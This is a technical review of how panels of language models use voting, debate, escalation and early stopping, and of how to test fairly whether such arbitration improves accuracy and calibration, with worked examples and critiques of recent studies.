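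None of these scores measured disagreement. Bouchard excluded repeated sampling because of its cost, so we don't yet know whether a panel's disagreement would separate the two models' errors any better. When a question is recognizably hard before any model answers it, even one cheap first attempt may be wasted. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) finds that trying models in sequence helps only if the quality of an answer can be estimated much better after seeing it than before.

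### Switching models when answers vary

ModelSwitch calls another model when a model's own answers are inconsistent. With two models and at most sixteen runs, the stronger model answers eight times. If those answers don't all match, the other model also answers eight times. A weighted vote then decides the final answer.

The rule relies on consistent answers usually being right. Chen and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per question from six models on two sets of mathematics questions and found correlations between entropy and accuracy with magnitudes of 0.6 to 1.0. On some questions a model gave the same wrong answer every time, but these were far fewer than the questions it consistently got right.

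Across six benchmarks, ModelSwitch used 34% fewer runs than its budget. It averaged 9.2 runs on GSM8K and 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, which implies that the first model's answers all agreed on about 85% of GSM8K questions and a third of MMLU-Pro questions. Two earlier methods that stop sampling a single model early saved about as many runs but were less accurate overall.

With two equally weighted models, stopping early can't change the winning answer. After an 8–0 vote from the first model, the second can at most force an 8–8 tie, which goes to the first. With three models it can, because the other two could outvote the first. Even with two models, stopping early can change the apparent confidence, since the recorded vote share is 1.0 when the full vote might have ended 8–8.

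### Debating only the disputed questions

*ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) has GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus answer separately and starts a debate only if they disagree. It skips the debate if the top answer's vote share is at least 0.67. Niu and Zhang describe this as two of the three models agreeing, but two thirds is slightly less than 0.67, and the reported results make sense only if all three had to agree. A debate lasts up to three rounds and ends early if all three models agree. The final vote ignores answers whose text is very different from the others.

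The table shows results on 200 questions from each benchmark. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's plain-vote results, assuming the vote used the same first answers.

| Benchmark | Unanimous at the start | Accuracy when unanimous | Disputed: plain vote | Disputed: after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 17.0% | 91.2% | 42% | 60.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.5% | 99.4% | 38% | 71.4% |
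| MMLU | 75.0% | 95.3% | 64% | 74.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.5% | 96.3% | 55% | 71.4% |

These gains are larger than expected from the earlier experiments in which copies of one model debated. Different models may have had more new information to exchange. But each call was limited to 1,024 tokens, so the debate may have helped partly by giving the models more tokens to work with.

Debating every question with the same models was less accurate than debating only the disputed ones, by 2 points on MATH (only four questions) and 5.5 to 7.5 points on the other benchmarks. On GSM8K and MMLU, it was even less accurate than the plain vote, perhaps because debate overturned right answers that the models already shared. Without a fixed format for final answers, ARMOR-MAD's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.5% to 89.5%, because different ways of writing the same number hid agreement.

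The computation saved depends on how often the models agree. Compared with debating every question, ARMOR-MAD used about 18% fewer tokens on MMLU-Pro and 10% fewer on MATH.

Niu and Zhang also tried starting debates according to the models' stated confidence. Accuracy on MATH fell from 65.5% to 51.5%, close to the 50.5% from a plain vote. This may be because the models usually claimed to be confident, so the system rarely held a debate.

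With the costs used above, the unanimous answers on all four benchmarks are safe to accept. The debated answers have an average accuracy of 60% to 74%, below the 0.8 threshold, so without a way to identify those more likely to be correct, they would still need human review. Debate would then add expense unless it also made the review cheaper.

### Predicting whether a debate will help

ARMOR-MAD has to run three models before it can decide. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, base the decision on a single response:

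1. A model answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative, and states its confidence in each.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, readability and the type of question.
3. A small neural network turns the features and the stated confidence into a score. If the score is below 0.7, the system starts a debate.

The team trained the network on one set of medical questions and one set of questions about images, then tested the system on six other datasets with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Debating every question would have corrected 11.9% of the answers on MedQA, a medical exam, but made 6.6% wrong. On GSM8K, it would have corrected 19.1% and made 14.0% wrong. Debating only the questions selected by a good trigger can therefore be more accurate than debating all of them.

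| Method | MedQA accuracy | MedQA tokens | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 76.6% | 653 | 86.8% | 71.3% |
| Vote of five runs | 77.3% | 3,482 | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 | 89.5% | 76.4% |
| GroupDebate | 80.2% | 16,832 | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 1,300 | 89.2% | 84.8% |

iMAD's saving of up to 92% is relative to GroupDebate, a compute-heavy method in which five solvers debate in subgroups. Relative to an ordinary debate on MedQA, the saving is still 68%. On MMLU, iMAD was slightly less accurate than debating every question. It started only about half of the debates that would have corrected an answer, perhaps because wrong answers to short factual questions show few signs of hesitation.

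On GSM8K, iMAD started debates on 21.9% of questions, and nearly three quarters of those debates corrected a wrong answer. This result needs more caution because the single-response accuracy of 71.3% is suspiciously low for school mathematics, on which Niu and Zhang report 92% for GPT-4o mini. The iMAD experiment limited responses to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. If so, the classifier may partly have learned to recognise unfinished answers.

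The team says the classifier finds errors that a debate can correct, but its training labels record only whether the first answer was right. Training it to predict the gain from a debate, as Jitkrittum and colleagues propose for escalation, would better match the decision of whether to start one. The classifier does appear to work better than stated confidence alone. DOWN, a method that starts a debate when confidence is below 0.8, was less accurate on all six datasets, though nobody had tuned its threshold for them.

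### Choosing how to interact in each round

A system can also decide during the exchange how the solvers should interact. Huang, Miin and Liu, in *Adaptive Coopetition*, let each solver choose between collaborating and competing after every step of reasoning. A separate model, the *verifier*, scores how promising the reasoning looks. Each solver then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

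$$\frac{\text{total change in the verifier's score after } a}{N(a)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ counts how often the solver has taken that action, $N$ counts all its actions and $C$ is about 1.22. The first term favours what has worked, and the second favours what the solver has tried less.

Suppose a solver has collaborated six times with an average gain of 0.10 and competed three times with an average gain of 0.05. The value is 0.84 for collaborating and 1.10 for competing, so the solver competes next, although collaboration has worked better. With so few rounds and such small gains, the rule mostly alternates between the two.

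Three different models using this method solved 54% of a set of hard mathematics problems, while groups of identical models solved 42% to 52%. On 2,000 problems, solvers changed a wrong answer to a right one 1,016 times and a right one to a wrong one 102 times. The evidence for the selection formula itself is weak. A simpler rule, which collaborates whenever the verifier's score is above 0.5, made 1,401 corrections, while the formula made 509. The team calls the formula more efficient but doesn't report the simpler rule's accuracy or how much computing it used. Both this method and choosing a communication pattern by its CAGE-CAL confidence run the full exchange on every question, so neither saves computing on easy questions.

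### Matching the next step to the disagreement

A further step is worth taking only if its result could change the decision, and the type of disagreement suggests which steps could.

If one model's answers vary, more runs can show which answer it gives most often. When the right answer to a two-option question comes up in 60% of runs, a majority vote is right 68% of the time with five runs and 79% with fifteen. But repeated sampling only estimates the model's most likely answer, as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) points out, and that answer may be wrong. If the answers vary because the question is ambiguous, as when "opened" could refer to the first train or the mayor's ceremony, clarifying the question will help more than sampling.

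If *each model is consistent but the models differ*, more runs won't settle the disagreement. When one model always returns 1874 and another always returns 1881, ten more runs of each add ten votes for each answer. The system needs evidence neither model has used, such as a newspaper report, or a stronger arbiter that can find the mistake in one model's reasoning.

If *similar models agree*, only a different model or an outside source is likely to reveal a shared error. Suppose unanimous answers are right 95% of the time. Accepting one then carries an expected loss of 0.5, so if each check also adds 0.5, checking every answer can't reduce the total loss. Checking one answer in twenty adds only 0.025 per question and shows whether accuracy is still 95%. If accuracy has fallen to 85%, the expected loss from accepting is 1.5, and routinely consulting the independent solver from the earlier example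 would lower that to about 1.24.

Only parts of this scheme have experimental support:

| Signal | Next step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One model's answers vary | More runs | Tested. More runs raised accuracy, but ModelSwitch did better by calling a second model |
| One model's answers vary | Clarify the question | Inference. Studies show that ambiguity causes variation, but didn't test this as a rule for choosing the next step |
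| Consistent models differ | New evidence or a stronger arbiter | Partly tested. A supervisor that searched on disputed points improved forecasts slightly, and ARMOR-MAD's debates improved disputed answers |
| Similar models agree | Occasional check by a different model | Partly tested. Hamidieh and colleagues showed that other models can reveal a consistent model's errors, but how often to check is inference |

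No experiment among these compares the whole scheme with spending the same budget in one fixed way.

### What a stopping rule guarantees

Systems that sample one answer at a time need a rule for when to stop. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a common one, Adaptive-Consistency. It uses the vote counts of the two leading answers to calculate the probability that the leader would stay ahead of the runner-up after unlimited further sampling, and stops when that probability passes a threshold. The calculation assumes that, before any votes, the leader's true share of the votes between the two was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After four matching answers, the probability is $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 0.97, which is enough to stop at a threshold of 0.95.

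This 0.97 is the rule's confidence that it has found the model's most common answer, which may still be wrong. It also depends on the starting assumption. If a model gives two answers equally often, its first four runs agree 12.5% of the time, and the rule then stops with 97% confidence in a majority that doesn't exist. Each further run gives the rule another chance to make this mistake.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds however often one checks. The method works like a bet whose stake starts at 1, grows by half each time a chosen answer appears, and halves each time its rival appears. If the rival is at least as common, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. It takes eight matching answers to push the stake past 20 (to 25.6), twice as many answers as Adaptive-Consistency needed.

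The full method uses a stricter limit because it must also rule out a more common answer that hasn't appeared yet. One must choose the answer before collecting the runs used to test it. The guarantee still concerns only the model's most common answer, as Ota and colleagues state.

Other rules use stronger evidence than repetition. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* compares an answer reasoned out in words with one calculated by a program, and treats agreement between them as a strong reason to stop sampling. *CGES* (2025) weights each answer by the model's confidence and stops when one answer has enough total support, so it depends on how reliable those confidence estimates are.

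### Why early stopping inflates the vote share

Stopping as soon as the answers agree raises the vote share even when it changes no final answers. In the earlier example, each solver is right 60% of the time on two-option questions, with independent errors. One system always uses five runs, while another stops after three if they all match and otherwise continues to five.

| Final vote | Always five runs | Stops after 3–0 | Chance that the majority is right |
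|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 8.8% of questions | – | 88% |
| 3–0 | – | 28.0% of questions | 77% |
| 4–1 | 33.6% of questions | 20.2% of questions | 77% |
| 3–2 | 57.6% of questions | 51.8% of questions | 60% |

The two systems always choose the same answer, because two more votes can't overturn a 3–0 lead. Both are right 68.3% of the time, and the one that stops at 3–0 uses 4.4 runs on average instead of five. But its average vote share is 0.75 instead of 0.70, and 28% of its panels are unanimous instead of 8.8%, because about two thirds of the panels that stopped at 3–0 would have had at least one dissenting vote if they had continued.

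A recalibration map fitted to the five-run system assigns 0.88 to a unanimous vote. When applied to the system that stops early, it overstates confidence by 11 points on more than a quarter of the questions. With an acceptance threshold of 0.8, this error leads the system to accept 3–0 answers that it should send for review, because their true probability of being correct is 0.77.

In this example, the chance of being right depends only on the majority's lead, so a 3–0 majority and a 4–1 majority are equally likely to be right. Recording the vote counts instead of the vote share would therefore solve the problem here, but it isn't enough for real questions because they vary in difficulty. Questions that continue past the first stage tend to be harder, so the later votes and the stronger model's answers will be less reliable than their overall accuracy suggests.

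ARMOR-MAD has the same problem in a more extreme form. The final vote share is 1.0 whether the models agreed at the start or only after a debate. Answers were right 91% to 99% of the time when the models agreed at the start, but only 60% to 74% of the time across all debated questions, including any that never reached agreement.

The confidence map therefore has to come from the complete system, with its stopping rule switched on. The data for each labelled question should include the vote counts, where the system stopped, which models it called and whether the final answer was right. The map should then have separate probabilities for answers accepted at the start, after more runs, after a debate and after escalation, with groups merged if they have too few questions. Once the system is in use, a small random share of the questions that would have stopped early should run to the full budget,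 to show how often the extra votes would have changed the answer. Changing the stopping rule, even from three matching answers to four, requires a new map.

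## Testing whether arbitration improved calibration

An arbitrated panel often uses more computing per question than the system it replaces and, unlike that system, has a confidence map fitted to labelled questions. Either difference can lower the measured calibration error even if arbitration has no effect, so in a fair test the alternatives also need both.

### A protocol with three baselines

1. Split the labelled questions into a fitting half and a test half, keeping rewordings of the same question together. Use only the fitting half to choose the panel, the prompts, the stopping rule and the best single model.
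2. Set one budget per question for every system, in tokens or money. Count the arbiter's calls too.
3. Run the arbitrated panel and three baselines. These are the best single solver with its stated confidence, the panel's plain vote share, and the vote share from repeated runs of the best model. The single solver can spend its budget on longer reasoning.
4. Recalibrate all four systems on the fitting half, using the same method.
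5. Score them on the test half and compare them question by question.

If labels are scarce, one can fit on a random half, score on the other half, and average the results over several splits. *Aggregating Soft Labels from Crowd Annotations Improves Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses five such splits to compare models after temperature scaling.

A fitted arbiter is almost certain to look good if it isn't compared with a recalibrated vote share. In Huang and colleagues' tests of CAGE-CAL, recalibrating the vote share alone achieved almost nine tenths of the trained method's reduction in ECE. Leaving out recalibration can also make an arbiter look worse than it is. On TruthfulQA, a model that judged the panel's answers had an ECE of 55%, far worse than the raw vote share's 25%, yet it ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.71. Comparing the unfitted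 scores by ECE alone would have favoured the vote share, even though it was less informative.

Comparing a panel with repeated sampling shows whether the panel adds anything beyond the effect of extra computing. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debates among small models, with three solvers and three rounds. Debate beat a single run by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three question sets where there was room to improve. Compared with a vote of nine independent runs, debate showed no gain on two of those sets and scored 2.3 points lower on the third.

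Comparing debate with another method at nine calls each still favors debate, because the models reread a longer transcript each round and so use more tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model told to work carefully and check itself scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions with 619 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. But longer reasoning isn't a dependable substitute for debate, since the same instruction lowered another model's accuracy on hard arithmetic from 24.7% to 18.7%.

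Some panels beat repeated sampling on a similar budget. *PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, includes a test on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions in which debate did so by 1.3 points and Mixture-of-Agents by 2.7. In another set of results it reviews, multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 42% of comparisons but beat a vote of five runs in only 25%. These figures all measure accuracy, but equal budgets matter for calibration too, because a vote share from more runs is less noisy.

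### Shift and signal

Suppose a system lowers every confidence by the same amount $d$. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change (as long as no confidence hits zero). The squared error of each answer becomes

$$(p-d-y)^2=(p-y)^2-2d(p-y)+d^2.$$

Lowering every confidence by $d$ changes the average Brier score by $d^2-2dg$, where $g$ is the average confidence minus the accuracy. For an overconfident system, any reduction smaller than $2g$ lowers the Brier score, and the best reduction, $d=g$, lowers it by $g^2$. ECE usually falls as well. Both measures can therefore improve even if the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a similar effect in temperature scaling, where fitted temperatures of 5 to 10 reduced ECE by lowering confidence on all questions.

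A *signal*, by contrast, lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. Computing the average change in confidence separately for right and wrong answers distinguishes the two.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, made this comparison on 100 programming tasks. Three models each wrote patches, and another run of the same model then estimated the probability that the patch worked. The reviewer only had to judge the patch in the standard review, but had to look for bugs first in the adversarial review. The arrows below go from standard to adversarial review.

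| Model | Patches that worked | ECE | AUROC | Confidence drop, working patches | Confidence drop, failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

ECE fell by a similar amount for all three models, but GPT's confidence fell equally on working and failed patches, and it ranked them no better. Platt scaling of the standard review gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial review. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches and AUROC rose, which suggests a real signal, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant ($p=0.18$ and $p=0.09$).

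The error of 0.01 is probably too low to be reliable. On 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated reviewer that said 35% every time would miss the observed success rate by about 0.04 on average, just by chance. Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the curve on different tasks from the ones they used to measure the error, and a figure this low suggests they didn't. The conclusion about GPT should still hold, because 0.30 is far from anything chance would produce.

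GPT's average overconfidence fell from 0.39 to 0.26. By the formula for a shift, a constant shift of that size would lower the Brier score by 0.085, close to the reported fall of 0.09. A constant shift also accounts for all of Gemini's improvement in Brier score and about three quarters of Claude's. All three models would have scored better by ignoring the patches and always stating their overall success rate. GPT's Brier score would then have been 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the adversarial review.

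The study also combined an estimate made before the model attempted the task with one made after the patch was written. Keeping the lower of the two cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 but left AUROC about the same, at 0.57. Keeping the higher one raised ECE to 0.44 but also raised AUROC to 0.68. The pattern was the same for Claude. Anyone choosing a rule by ECE would therefore have kept the lower estimate, even though the higher one gave a better ranking. The intervals are wide here too.

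Disagreement among the three models is harder to interpret. When they estimated success before any attempt, they agreed on pass or fail for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those agreements were right. Under adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were right. Kaddour and colleagues take this as a sign that the disagreement reflects real uncertainty. But most patches failed, so lower estimates alone would also have made more of the agreements right, by moving predictions from "pass" to "fail".

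### A panel of medical specialists

Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, reports one of the larger calibration gains for a panel. The system runs an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with four prompts, one for each of four medical specialties. Each specialist answers a multiple-choice question with an explanation and a confidence $C$. The model then writes four questions that check facts in the explanation, and answers them twice, once with the explanation in view and once without. If a share $I$ of the pairs don't match, the specialist's score becomes

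$$S=C(1-I).$$

A specialist with 0.9 confidence and two mismatches out of four ends up at 0.45. The system chooses the option with the highest total score and derives a final confidence from the scores and the vote.

These are the results on 250 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam:

| System | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.899 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
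| One specialist with fact checks | 54.4% | 0.424 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with fact checks | 59.2% | 0.569 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

The full system cut ECE by 74%, to 0.091, but AUROC reached only 0.630. The ECE gain came mainly from fact checks, which halved a single specialist's ECE but slightly worsened its ranking. The panel without fact checks hardly changed ECE. It raised AUROC a little on this question set and the study's three others, but the gain here was only 0.013. Most of the rise in AUROC came from adding fact checks to the panel, so Martinez's conclusion that the panel drives the ranking is too simple.

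Much of the ECE gain appears to come from a drop in average confidence. The single specialist's ECE of 0.355 is exactly its average confidence minus its accuracy, and the fact checks can only lower a specialist's confidence score. They lowered the single specialist's confidence so much that it became underconfident by 12 points.

Martinez leaves out recalibrated baselines because the system is meant for settings without labelled answers. That is a fair reason not to use recalibration, but readers still need a baseline to judge an ECE of 0.091. Suppose someone labelled 50 similar questions and used the system's accuracy on them as the confidence for every later answer. On 250 new questions, that constant would have an ECE of about 0.06 on average. It couldn't rank answers, but an AUROC of 0.630 isn't much better than chance.

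The choice of baseline also makes the accuracy gain look larger. The table's single-specialist baseline is the respiratory specialist, which scored 54.4%. Two other specialists each scored 58.4% alone, so the full system beat the best specialist by two questions out of 250. The full system also made about sixteen times as many model calls as one specialist, and Martinez says it still needs to be compared with repeated sampling at equal compute.

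Finally, Martinez selected mainly exam questions on which the four specialists disagreed, and added some on which they agreed, so the sample was not random. This gives a panel more opportunity to change answers than ordinary questions would. It also means that the calibration figures don't carry over to the full exam, as Martinez acknowledges.

### Sampling error and bins

If a bin holds 50 answers and 80% are right, the standard error of that accuracy is

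$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50}}=0.057.$$

The true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the standard error takes 200 answers in the bin.

These errors don't cancel in ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps. A perfectly calibrated system with 250 answers in five such bins would have a measured ECE of about 0.045 on average, or about 0.064 with ten bins of 25. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that measured ECE overestimates the true binned error on average. The bias is usually larger for a system whose confidences spread over many bins, which puts an informative system at a disadvantage against one that gives nearly the same confidence every time.

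For bins fixed in advance, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an upper limit on the true binned ECE that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\text{measured ECE}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 250 questions and 95% confidence, the added margin is 0.155, so if the measured ECE is 0.091, we can conclude only that the true value is below about 0.25. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 2,400 questions. Resampling the test questions gives a narrower range, 0.064 to 0.159 for the medical system. But some of the paper's ranges must contain a mistake. On 250 questions from Indian medical exams, the single specialist's ECE is 0.469, which is outside its published range of 0.319 to 0.439.

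ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports ECE values from 0.133 to 0.156 for one set of confidences under five binning rules. The methods it compares ranked in the same order under every rule, which is the result to look for in a test of arbitration.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows how misleading the order can be even with stable bins. The study compared three kinds of confidence on the same 842 test questions, using small Qwen models.

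| Source of confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Predicted from the model's internal activity | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement has the worst ECE. It still has the best Brier score because its resolution is twice that of stated confidence. Stated confidence has a low ECE mainly because its values stay close to the overall accuracy of 28%. Stated confidence and internal activity are practically tied on ECE with ten bins, but not with fifteen.

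### When arbitration changes the answers

When an arbiter overrules the vote, the two are scored on different answers, so an improvement can look like a failure. Suppose a panel has high confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and low confidence on another 50 and gets 20 right. Its AUROC is 0.77. An arbiter then corrects 20 of the low-confidence errors and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises from 65% to 85%, but AUROC falls to 0.60 because the arbiter removed errors that were easy to recognise. If both systems are recalibrated, the Brier score improves from 0.165 to 0.125.

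Evaluators can test whether arbitration improved calibration with two comparisons. In the first, they keep the vote's answers and check which confidence score better predicts whether those answers are correct. In the second, they compare the complete systems, each with its own answers, and count how many wrong answers the arbiter corrected and how many correct answers it replaced with wrong ones.

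Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, points out that the number of answers that change between right and wrong limits what an experiment can detect. If arbitration has no effect, the chance that six changes all go in the same direction is $2\times(1/2)^6=0.03$. With five changes, it is 0.06, so a paired test at the usual 5% level needs at least six. Sethi's baseline made only four errors on 60 school mathematics problems, so even an arbiter that corrected all four and introduced no new errors could not have produced a significant result. The test would have needed 157 problems to detect a true improvement of 5 percentage points 80% of the time.

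The same experiment shows why every system should start from the same stored answers. Three of Sethi's methods could replace an answer when confidence was low. None did so on the mathematics problems, yet each got one more right than the baseline. Each method's first answer came from a separate request, and on one problem the model didn't always return the same answer to an identical prompt.

### Moving to another subject

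Testing a confidence map on a held-out half of the data it was fitted on doesn't show whether it works on data from other sources. The medical system has no fitted map, but its calibration also varied between datasets. On the US-style questions, its average confidence was 0.57 and its accuracy was 59%. On the Indian ones, its average confidence was 0.55 but its accuracy was only 44%, and its ECE was nearly twice as high (0.176, compared with 0.091). DiscoUQ's ECE more than doubled when the solvers communicated in a way it hadn't been trained on.

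To check this, leave one whole subject out of the fitting half and report its results separately.

### Which results count as an improvement

The fairest single measure is the Brier score on the test half after every system has been recalibrated. The table applies when arbitration is compared with the strongest of the three baselines and the difference is larger than sampling error.

| Result | Interpretation |
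|---|---|
| Lower Brier score on the same answers | The probabilities are better |
| Lower Brier score on different answers | The system is better overall, but the gain may come from accuracy alone |
| Lower ECE, with AUROC no worse | Calibration improved. If AUROC is unchanged, look for a shift that a simpler map could match |
| Lower ECE and lower AUROC on the same answers | Not an improvement unless the Brier score also falls |
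| Higher AUROC on the same answers, with ECE unchanged or worse | The ranking is better. Refit the map, then check the Brier score |
| Higher accuracy at fixed coverage | The system is better at choosing what to answer, if the gain exceeds the gain in overall accuracy |

*Accuracy at fixed coverage* is the accuracy on, say, the 80% of questions with the highest confidence. It shows how good the accepted answers are, but ties at the cutoff can distort it. Sethi kept the top 30 of 50 answers and found all 30 right. But the cutoff fell within a group of eight tied answers, and ordering them differently could have given 96.7%. Vote shares from small panels often tie, so the figure to report is the average accuracy over random orderings of the tied answers.

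A better ranking also doesn't mean that the system can fix the errors it identifies. On 30 tasks in a text-based household game, one of Sethi's scores had an AUROC of 0.990. The method that used this score to decide when to replace an action completed the same 11 tasks as the baseline, with 4.6 times as many calls. Such a score could still help decide which results to send to a person.
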